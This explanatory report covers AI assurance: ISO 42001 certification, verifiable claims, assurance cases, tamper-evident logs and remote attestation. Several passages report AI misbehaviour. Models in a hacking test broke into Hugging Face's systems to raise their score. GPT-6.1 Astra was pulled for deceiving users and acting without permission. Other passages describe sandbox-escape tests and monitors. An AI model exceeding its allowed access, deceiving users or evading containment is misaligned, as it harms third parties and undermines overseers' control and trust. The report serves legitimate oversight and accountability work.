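Certification bodies are not allowed to provide their ISO 42001 clients with consultancy on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The rules on internal audits and confidential records are much the same as for ISO 27001, but under ISO 42001 the records can include source code and raw data.

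Every certificate must also state that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, sets out the related general rules. A client must not imply that the certification body has certified a product, or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. The certification body must act on misleading references to certification, for example by suspending the certificate or publicising the breach. The invented developer could therefore advertise a certified AI management system, but claiming "our model is ISO 42001 certified" would break the rules.

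### Certificates issued before the rules

Accreditation bodies began work on ISO 42001 before these rules existed. Until July 2025, they assessed certification bodies against the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus whatever each accreditation body added about AI. It is therefore unclear how much assurance an accredited certificate from that period provides.

In Britain, UKAS ran a pilot to accredit certification bodies. *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from BMTA, a trade association for testing and measurement, reported in July that UKAS had six applicants and was still establishing the competence criteria for its own assessors. BSI was later the first certification body to complete the process, and UKAS accredited it on the basis of ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, along with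 ANAB's own accreditation rule.

According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026), an unofficial online guide, certification became credible only in the second half of 2025. This seems too harsh, because the general rules already required competent and impartial auditors, and ISO (2023) had published a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 that certification bodies could consult. But a customer cannot tell from the word "accredited" on an early certificate how much the auditors had to know about AI. The customer can ask the certification body who was on the audit team and whether the body has since used the new rules in its surveillance audits.

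### Who holds a certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025, about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, and described itself as "one of the first frontier AI labs" to have one. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB.

Anthropic said that the certificate independently validated its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. An audit of a management system can support that statement, within the certificate's scope. Anthropic also listed parts of the framework, including "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that systems behave as intended. A certificate of this kind does not establish that Schellman checked how Anthropic's models behave, though a reader could easily conclude that from the list. Anthropic also hoped that the certificate would give the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI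 safety". The certificate is weaker evidence of that commitment, because auditors can confirm that a company has a procedure for weighing risks but cannot tell how it will weigh them when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Among other developers, the AI Governance Handbook lists IBM as holding ISO 42001 certification for its Granite models. OpenAI's July 2026 product list does not mention an ISO 42001 certificate, although the company may hold one.

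Nobody publishes an official worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO 42001. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), from the training company NovelVista, cites an industry estimate of about 350 by the middle of the year. Both companies make money from interest in the standard, and they may have counted different things. The summary of ISO's 2024 survey does not include ISO 42001. The survey counted 96,709 ISO 27001 certificates, so 350 to 500 organisations would mean one for every 190 to 280 of those certificates.

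More certificates are likely to follow. In 2025 UKAS had seven certification bodies, including Schellman, close to accreditation and another 12 working on their applications. By November, BSI was calling the AI certification market "crowded".

### Process or product

The main criticism of ISO 42001 is that it certifies how a company manages AI but sets no limit on what the AI may do. If two developers found that their new models gave useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, one might cancel the release, while the other might record the risk, add a filter, have a senior manager accept the remaining risk and release the model. Both could keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures and the law.

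*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an ISO 42001 certificate attests to a documented, audited process, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. Nor does the certificate create a presumption of conformity under European Union law, which relies on separate standards. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, observes that ISO 42001 has no technical classification of AI failures and no way to quantify a system's risk. Two auditors could therefore approve risk assessments that can't be compared with each other.

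Defenders can reply that ISO never meant the certificate to stand alone. ISO explains in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that certification of an AI management system can form part of a scheme for certifying products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065. The product certifier would test the AI system and could use the management certificate to avoid repeating work.

Product tests also need a process behind them, because a test of the version a developer released in March is weak evidence about the version it releases in June. A working management system gives outsiders some reason to expect that the developer will run the tests again and someone will read the results. This matters more for AI than for products that stay the same for years, because developers change their models often.

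The reply depends on someone setting requirements for the product, but companies can get an ISO 42001 certificate without joining a product scheme. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which sets detailed criteria for individual AI applications under six headings, including fairness, reliability, and safety and security. The paper uses the catalogue for self-certification, which is a first-party check. There is not yet an agreed standard for a rigorous audit of frontier models, as Krywko reported in September 2026. A frontier developer's certificate therefore covers only the process half of the arrangement that ISO describes, because there is no comparable product certificate.

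Research has not settled whether ISO 42001's process requirements do much good by themselves. *CORTEX* cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in clinics and logistics that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These gains benefit the organisations, but customers may trust a certified company more without its AI being any safer. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) rates ten governance instruments, including ISO 42001, on eight dimensions and argues for independent certification of trustworthy AI. It compares the instruments with each other, so it cannot show whether certified companies' systems cause less harm than others.

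A direct test would compare the AI systems of certified and uncertified companies. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. There are also too few certified companies for most comparisons. If serious AI failures were about as common as the security breaches in the earlier calculation, and certification prevented a fifth of them, a study would need about 6,700 companies in each group. Fewer than 500 organisations held a certificate in early 2026, and only a few of those build frontier models.

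## How a vague promise becomes a claim that can be tested

With ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates covering the whole company, the invented developer could show that it manages its security and its AI in an orderly way, but a buyer would still not know whether its statement about its weights is true. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues started instead with a developer's statement and asked what the developer could show an outsider who had no reason to take its word.

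### What makes a claim verifiable

Under their definition, a verifiable claim has to be falsifiable, so it must be precise enough that some finding would count against it. The evidence and arguments need only make the claim more or less likely to be true.

Developers' promises vary a lot in how easily they can be tested. If a developer promises to follow its own stated data usage rules, an auditor can check the developer's records against them. A promise not to sell AI systems "intended to cause harm" is harder to test, because it depends on what the developer intended. A promise to act in line with society's interests is almost impossible to test, since people disagree about what those interests are.

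In a more recent example, OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that ISO 42001 is among the standards that inform its approach to safety risks. A company can be informed by a standard just by reading it, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would refute this. "We hold an ISO 42001 certificate that covers the team training our models" would be verifiable, because a customer could ask for the certificate and read its scope.

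Computer scientists often use "verify" in a stricter sense. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that a technical claim is true under certain assumptions. The invented developer could try to prove that its permission software opens the weights only for the 20 accounts on a list. Such a proof would cover every possible request, whereas a test covers only the requests somebody tried. But the proof would not show that the list is correct, or that no researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop without the permission software.

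Proofs about AI models themselves are much harder. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues identified three obstacles: people often can't say exactly what a model should do for every input, some systems are hard to describe as mathematical objects, and real models were too large for the available techniques. Researchers had made some progress on pointwise robustness, which means that a model withstands a defined set of disturbances to a single input. A proof of this for one photograph of a stop sign would not cover another photograph. Brundage and colleagues therefore used "verify" in a looser sense, for claims that evidence can make likely or unlikely but will probably never make certain.

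### Why the 2020 authors wanted such claims

They started from the view that people affected by AI, and their representatives in government or civil society, deserve to be able to examine what developers say. Otherwise, people have to guess whether to use a system, and some will blindly trust or reject it.

They also expected standards to rise. If one developer can show how its systems fared when outside experts attacked them, customers and regulators can ask its competitors for the same evidence. If every company says only "we take security seriously", customers have no basis for asking more of any of them.

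The remaining reason concerned competition between developers. A company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners on safety has an incentive to do the same, and evidence of what those rivals do could weaken that incentive. OpenAI described a version of this problem in November 2026. In September it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A common standard would help only if laboratories could check that the others were following it.

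"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) says verifiable claims are not enough for trustworthy AI development. A developer could make only true, well-supported claims and still have bad aims, ignore the communities it affects, or leave people without a remedy when a system harms them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Brundage and colleagues borrowed the assurance case from engineering as a way to organise the evidence for a claim. An assurance case is a documented argument that links a top-level claim, such as "this power station is safe", to its evidence. Safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, formally began in the UK's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers and regulators now also use them for cars with machine-learning systems, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

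One widely used way to build an assurance case is the Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) method. In practice it involves these steps:

1. State the top-level claim precisely.
2. Break it down into subclaims, and break those down further if necessary, until evidence can bear directly on each one.
3. Write down the argument for each link, explaining why the subclaims or the evidence would make the claim above them true.
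4. Attach the evidence, which can come from the design, the way people built the system, past experience, tests or formal analysis.
5. List the assumptions, meaning claims that the case asserts without justifying them.
6. Give the case to someone independent to challenge, and revise it when the system changes.

Arguments can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. For example, a deterministic argument that nobody can walk into a room is that its only door is locked. A probabilistic argument could cite tests in which the lock failed twice in 10,000 tries, and a qualitative one could cite an experienced locksmith's opinion that the lock is sound. An assurance case can combine all three types, so engineers often draw it as a diagram to show which evidence supports which claim.

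### The claim about the weights, worked through

The invented developer claims that "nobody outside a named group of 20 staff can copy the weights of our best model". This is falsifiable, but the wording has four problems. "Our best model" will mean a different model after the next release. "The weights" might or might not include checkpoints. "Nobody" includes the most capable intelligence agencies, and RAND doubted in 2024 that any developer could stop them. And a member of the group could copy the weights and give them to a friend without making the claim false, because the friend copied nothing.

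The company could rewrite its promise to say that during 2027, nobody outside a named group of 20 staff can obtain a usable copy of model M, or of any checkpoint from its last 30 days of training, unless they have the means of a leading state hacking group. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. The rewrite changes the company's claim from the first kind to the second and narrows what it covers. If the company saved one checkpoint a day for 90 days and backed each one up, the new claim covers 60 of the 180 copies.

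The company then has to ask how an outsider could get hold of a copy. They could find one that the company had lost track of, use an account with too many rights, get a copy from a member of the group, or break in. If none of these routes is open now and none opens during the year, the claim is true. That reasoning gives five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
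| Copies: the company knows where every covered copy is | an automated search of all its storage for files that match the weights | nobody has altered a copy so much that the search misses it |
| Accounts: only the 20 staff have accounts that can open a copy | the access rights of every account, compared with the 20 names | the system reports access rights correctly |
| Insiders: no member of the group can take a copy out alone | the settings that require a second person's approval, and a staged attempt to get round them | two members do not work together |
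| Break-ins: attackers cannot get round the access controls | an outside red team's report, encrypted storage, closed network routes | the red team was as good as the attackers named in the claim |
| Changes: the other four subclaims stay true throughout 2027 | alerts for new copies and new access rights, and repeat tests every quarter | staff act on the alerts |

Some developers already have evidence of this kind. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the steps OpenAI took to secure that model. For an outsider, this is still only a declaration. Before relying on encryption in an assurance case, a reviewer would want to see the settings and find out who holds the keys.

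The argument also assumes that the list of routes is complete. The list leaves out attackers who ask the model millions of questions and use the answers to reconstruct part of it. The company could add a subclaim about them or say openly that it has not considered them. It should also include evidence against the claim, such as the entry in its risk register that rated theft of the weights as unlikely but possible.

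Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the subclaim about copies, 99% in accounts, 90% in insiders, 80% in break-ins and 90% in changes. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer's confidence that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61.

If the doubts are related, the result could lie between 54% (100% minus all five doubts added together) and 80% (the confidence in the weakest subclaim). The percentages are invented, and real reviewers would struggle to justify such exact ones, but the calculation helps in deciding what to do next. Perfect evidence about accounts would raise the 61% by less than one point, while hiring a better red team that raised confidence about break-ins to 90% would add nearly eight.

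### Where the ISO 27001 certificate fits

The company's current certificate covers customer service, so its auditors could have confirmed that the network route from the support system to the training cluster is closed. That would be evidence about one way to break in. The certificate gives no direct evidence about copies, accounts, insiders or changes to the cluster.

If the company extended the scope to the research staff and the cluster, the certificate would support more of the case. Auditors would examine how the company keeps its inventory, reviews access rights and responds to alerts. This would help most with the subclaim about changes, which depends on staff following procedures for a whole year.

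The certificate would help much less with the subclaim about accounts, because auditors who sampled 15 of the company's 600 accounts would probably miss a single account with access it should not have. A program that compared all 600 with the list of names would find it, provided that the system reported access rights correctly. The certificate would also add little evidence about break-ins, since certification does not require staged attacks. The company should therefore cite the certificate as support for its procedures, alongside the direct tests.

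### The ten mechanisms

Few developers could produce such evidence in 2020. Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms of three kinds, using "mechanism" to mean any process or system that generates evidence about behaviour. Institutional mechanisms concern the incentives of the people who develop AI, software mechanisms concern particular AI systems, and hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines.

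| Heading | Mechanism | What the authors recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | third-party auditing | a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | red teaming | developers run exercises and share methods |
| Institutions | bias and safety bounties | developers try out rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| Institutions | sharing of incidents | developers tell others more about what went wrong |
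| Software | audit trails | standards bodies set requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | interpretability | developers and funders support research useful to auditors |
| Software | privacy-preserving machine learning | developers share tools and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | secure hardware | industry and academia develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | precise measurement of computing power | at least one developer accounts for a whole project in detail |
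| Hardware | computing power for academics | governments greatly increase funding |

### Five of the recommendations since 2020

A red team looks for flaws in a system by acting like an attacker. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to run such exercises, and also hoped for a community of red teamers from different organisations, so that smaller companies could share the cost. The largest developers now use red teaming in their work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with internal and external jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its restrictions) and described it as significantly more robust than its predecessors, but that comparison does not show how often attacks still succeed. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral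 failing grades overall.

Bounties let people whom no red team has hired look for problems. Security companies have long paid outsiders for reporting software bugs, and the 2020 paper proposed extending this to bias and safety. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reports a bug bounty programme of the older kind, for security flaws, to protect the company's training environments and algorithmic secrets. The invented developer could test its own claim by paying anyone who found a copy of the weights outside the approved store.

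Paying a bounty for each flaw found is harder when the flaw is bias, because people disagree about what counts as bias and how serious it is, and the developer may not know how to fix it. Twitter nevertheless ran a competition in 2021 that paid outsiders for finding bias in its image-cropping software. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a system has no flaws, because the reward may have been too small or few people may have looked.

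Developers have shared some serious incidents since 2020, though they were not always the first to do so. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, with some of their usual refusals reduced, when the models got online and searched for data that would improve their score. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported praise for OpenAI's frankness, but also that David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 report, did not want to celebrate the company for telling people about it.

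Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public the week before, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that it would report an incident no outsider had noticed. Better evidence came later in the year, when OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment (cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions) with six initial reports, listed on its *Safety Systems* page. The 2020 paper had proposed a neutral body that would collect incidents and remove the companies' names, so that companies had less to fear from reporting. It also noted that sharing some incidents does not prove that a company has shared all of them.

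Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers. A 2020 paper noted that researchers did not agree on a definition of the term, and called for explanations that give people insight and reflect what the model does. It warned that a clear but wrong explanation could create undeserved trust in a system. OpenAI now uses monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time. These monitors are useful for control, but they can raise an alarm without explaining why the model behaved as it did. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so an auditor cannot assume that a method that worked on last year's model still works.

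The 2020 paper argued that academics without a company's computing power could not repeat its experiments or properly test its largest systems. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computing power and other AI resources. But researchers would still need access to a company's models and code to check some claims. For example, OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, as a contribution to a common measure of progress. The figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that outsiders cannot verify them.

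### Safety cases at frontier developers

Researchers have since applied the assurance case to frontier AI as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this. "Safe enough" there means the system does not pose unacceptable risks, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

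Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, similarly required an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a highly capable model. For models at the highest capability level, it also required such safeguards during development.

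OpenAI began to use the term "safety case" for its own training in September 2026. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, call for evidence on how the model is trained to behave as intended, contained and monitored. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour appears as models become more capable.

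Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, staff write a safety case before a training run starts, setting out how the run could go wrong, and several senior managers review it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that each reviewer should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to get it right.

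OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model goes through three stages: research in sealed environments called sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. It must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether all its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach.

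That judgement is the top-level claim, and OpenAI's main argument for it is defence in depth, meaning that if one protection fails, others should prevent or limit the harm. The evidence includes tests in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape from their sandboxes. The company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

A second protection adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a sandbox lets through one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the attempts that get through the sandbox are also the cleverest, and the monitor misses half of those, one in 200 gets past both. A reviewer should therefore ask OpenAI for tests of the protections together.

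OpenAI's process can block a release. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But this is what standards call a first-party check, because OpenAI's own managers approve the safety cases, its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A safety case also needs an argument that the precautions it lists are enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list that would put the industry far ahead of where it was, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

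### Objections and replies

Some of the most important claims are hard to test in this way. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, while the public mostly cares about the general ones. A developer can measure how often a model refuses requests for help building a bomb, but not whether the model is "safe". Claims about future conduct are also hard to test. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and no evidence available today could show whether they would keep to that.

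Testing the narrow parts of a general claim still removes some doubt, and an assurance case lists the doubts that remain, but readers have to see that list. If a company writes "our weights are secure" on its website and puts the limits in a document that customers never open, the tested claim makes the broader, untested one seem more credible.

Developers also choose which claims to make. A company with excellent software and poorly guarded buildings could publish a flawless case about its software alone. The mechanisms in the 2020 paper were meant to let users, policymakers and civil society make more specific demands, so that developers would not be the only ones choosing the questions. But the paper acknowledges that nobody may make those demands. Consumers who care about privacy often use products that invade it, because the products are convenient or they like the brand.

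OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would take some of this choice away from individual companies. Each company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed an agreed capability threshold. But OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

A tidy argument can also conceal a weak premise. In the worked example, the claim could fail because of a route that nobody listed, and a figure such as 61% would make the omission harder to notice. People who have spent months building a case are badly placed to see what is missing from it. Supporters of assurance cases answer that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. METR could criticise Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because Anthropic had set out its reasoning instead of only asserting that the risk was low.

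This defence works only if critics can see the case and the evidence, and if somebody acts on what they find. Brundage and colleagues noted that people in marginalised communities, who often bear the worst harms from AI, may lack the power to get anything changed even after someone has shown that a developer's claim is false. They concluded that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence on the claims that matter most.

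## Logs, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as evidence

Most of the evidence for the invented developer's claim about its weights would come from the company's own computers, such as the list of accounts with access and the record of alerts. An administrator could edit those files before an audit. Four of the ten mechanisms in the 2020 report (audit trails, privacy-preserving machine learning, secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power) could make such edits detectable, or let an outsider check a fact without trusting the company. Some already work on a large scale, but others, such as proofs of how a developer trained a large model, are still research.

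### Audit trails

An audit trail is a chronological record of what happened to a system and who was responsible. Aircraft carry flight data recorders for this purpose, and IEC 61508, a safety standard used in nuclear power and many other industries, details which records engineers must keep. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues found no equivalent standard for AI. They wanted any future standard for AI audit trails to be free, since many standards are available only for a fee.

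*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that an audit trail for a language model should include the source and licence of each dataset, the version used in each training run, the test results behind each release, and the approvals and exceptions that managers granted. In its example, an imaginary bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, with which instructions, and who had approved it. Many organisations would have to piece this together from configuration files and email threads.

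Anyone with the right access can change an ordinary log file. To make changes detectable, engineers use a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number, often called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, uses a formula of this kind:

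hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means writing one after the other.

Suppose the invented developer logs how many gigabytes each account copies from the store that holds the weights. To keep the numbers small, this example computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the number of gigabytes, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The starting fingerprint is 1, so a first entry of 12 gigabytes gives 31 × 1 + 12 = 43.

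| Entry | Gigabytes copied | Fingerprint | Gigabytes after tampering | Fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 12 | 43 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 342 | 2 | 338 |
| 3 | 5 | 637 | 5 | 513 |
| 4 | 40 | 844 | 40 | 988 |

The second entry records that somebody copied 2,000 gigabytes, enough for the whole model. An administrator later changes the figure to 2. If the administrator leaves the fingerprints alone, the second fingerprint no longer matches its entry, and a simple program will detect the mismatch. If the administrator recalculates all the fingerprints, the log is consistent again, but its last fingerprint is now 988. An auditor who wrote down 844 on the day of the fourth entry will know that someone has rewritten the log.

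This toy function is easy to cheat. An entry of 6 gigabytes gives the same fingerprint as one of 2,000 gigabytes, because the two numbers differ by twice 997. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make such substitutes infeasible to find.

Without the auditor's note of 844, the recalculated log would look valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out a similar weakness in CloudTrail, Amazon's log for its cloud customers. CloudTrail can show that nobody has altered the log, but only to people who trust Amazon, so it cannot settle a dispute with Amazon. A plain hash chain also cannot show that entries are missing from the end of a log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that filters what an AI assistant can see on a user's screen, acknowledges this limitation in its own hash chain. In the example, the administrator could delete entries 2 to 4 and keep a valid log with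 one entry. *Mandato* deals with both problems by having an outside service timestamp a summary of the log at regular intervals. The company can then rewrite only what it has logged since the last timestamp.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. A dishonest company could show one version to a regulator and another to a customer, so auditors have to compare the log fingerprints they hold, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Even with strong cryptography, tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log.

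Crosby and Wallach also greatly reduced the amount of data needed for checking. Their program calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint remains for the whole log. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. For a log of 80 million entries, which has 27 levels, the proof is 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a simple chain. A developer could therefore let an auditor check the record of one access to the weights without handing over the rest of the log.

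Certificate Transparency is a public log of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries or omit events. If a researcher copies the weights to a USB drive using a program that does not write to the log, the chain of fingerprints stays intact. An auditor can test for such gaps by copying harmless files in several ways and checking that each copy appears in the log.

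### Remote attestation

A log depends on what the company's software chose to record. Remote attestation lets an outsider find out which software a distant machine is running, using a part of the machine that its owner cannot easily alter. Engineers often combine it with a secure enclave, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even an administrator should not be able to read what is inside. The procedure usually goes like this:

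1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key should never leave the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Engineers call this the measurement.
3. An outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its secret key.
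5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
6. The outsider compares the measurement with a published reference value, which is the fingerprint of software that someone has examined.

If everything matches, the outsider can send the machine confidential data, or the key that decrypts a model.

An AI server has more than one component to check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA AI chips. The processor produces a report on the protected software, and each AI chip produces one on itself. The AI chips release their encryption keys only after the checks succeed.

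An outsider can also check the result of a computation this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for funding agencies that use AI to score applications. The enclave signs a bundle containing fingerprints of the application and the output. Without the agency revealing the model, an applicant can verify that the approved model, scoring rules and instructions processed the file the agency received, that nobody changed the output afterwards, and that the result predates any dispute.

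A successful check proves only that a machine with a key certified by the manufacturer started up with software matching the reference value. That software could still have security flaws, so someone competent has to examine it first. An attacker who exploits a flaw after startup may leave the measurement unchanged. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer, which could have kept a copy of a key it certified. A machine running a dangerous model can also pass the check.

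The hypothetical developer could encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to machines with an approved measurement. If an auditor had examined the approved software and found no way to export the weights, outsiders would have good evidence about those machines. But attestation covers one machine at a time, so it could not rule out copies elsewhere, such as a checkpoint that a researcher copied to a laptop before the company introduced the system.

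In 2020 Brundage and colleagues hoped chip makers could go further and guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. They also suggested using attestation to check that a cloud provider was running the advertised model and not a cheaper one.

### What enclaves cost on AI chips

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their report, developers could run machine learning in enclaves on general-purpose processors, but not on the most specialised AI chips. They cited an experiment with ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes in an enclave, 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took outside. Accuracy was 90.8% in the enclave and 92.4% outside. An enclave does not itself change the arithmetic, so the lower accuracy probably came from other privacy measures in the same system.

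NVIDIA's recent AI chips have a confidential mode, which encrypts data moving between the processor and the AI chip and between AI chips. Three sets of measurements show how much speed developers lose by switching it on. Chrapek and Copik at ETH Zurich ran language models on the H100 chip (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith at Mozilla tested two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight of the newer B200 chips.

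| Measurement | Chip | Cost of the confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik, running models | H100 | 4–8% lower speed |
| Wang and colleagues, running models under heavy load | H100 | 10–17% lower speed |
| Asad and Grunseid, running models with well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% lower speed |
| Asad and Grunseid, running models with standard software | B200 | 30–40% lower speed |
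| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% longer |

Wang and colleagues report that the unprotected chip was 11.5% to 20.2% faster than the protected one. The table converts their figures into speed lost, to match the other measurements.

Most of the variation comes from software. The confidential mode hardly affects the calculations inside the chip, but each instruction the processor sends to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid imitated one step of text generation, which takes about 181 such instructions. The confidential mode made the step 2.4 times slower when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 4% slower when it sent them as a single bundle. Larger batches also reduce the overhead, because the chip does more work per instruction. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on NVIDIA's H200 was likewise high for small inputs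 and fell for larger ones.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures, although they list the configuration behind each result. They report larger slowdowns for training. Encrypting the traffic between the eight chips made training 10–13% slower, which would add 9 to 12 days to a 90-day run. With a more compact number format, one model trained 24% slower.

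Even these figures are weak evidence about training a frontier model. The largest model in the training tests had about 43 billion parameters and fitted on one server, while developers spread frontier training over many servers. On the tested hardware, the confidential mode also blocks a standard shortcut for moving data between servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance.

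None of these tests showed how well the protection works, either. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed the protection was secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests while Secure Boot, which checks a machine's software as it starts, was off.

### A deployed service: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a consumer service since 2024. When a request to its AI features is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how customers can be confident that the company's staff cannot read these requests.

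Apple publishes the measurement of every software release for these servers in an append-only public log. It also publishes the software within 90 days so that outside researchers can inspect it, and it pays for important findings. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and a secure enclave holds the keys that decrypt requests.

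Customers do not have to check anything themselves, because the phone compares the measurements automatically and researchers examine the software they represent. During the 90 days, phones may trust a release that nobody outside Apple has seen. However, Apple cannot remove a release from the log without detection, so a dishonest one would remain there as evidence.

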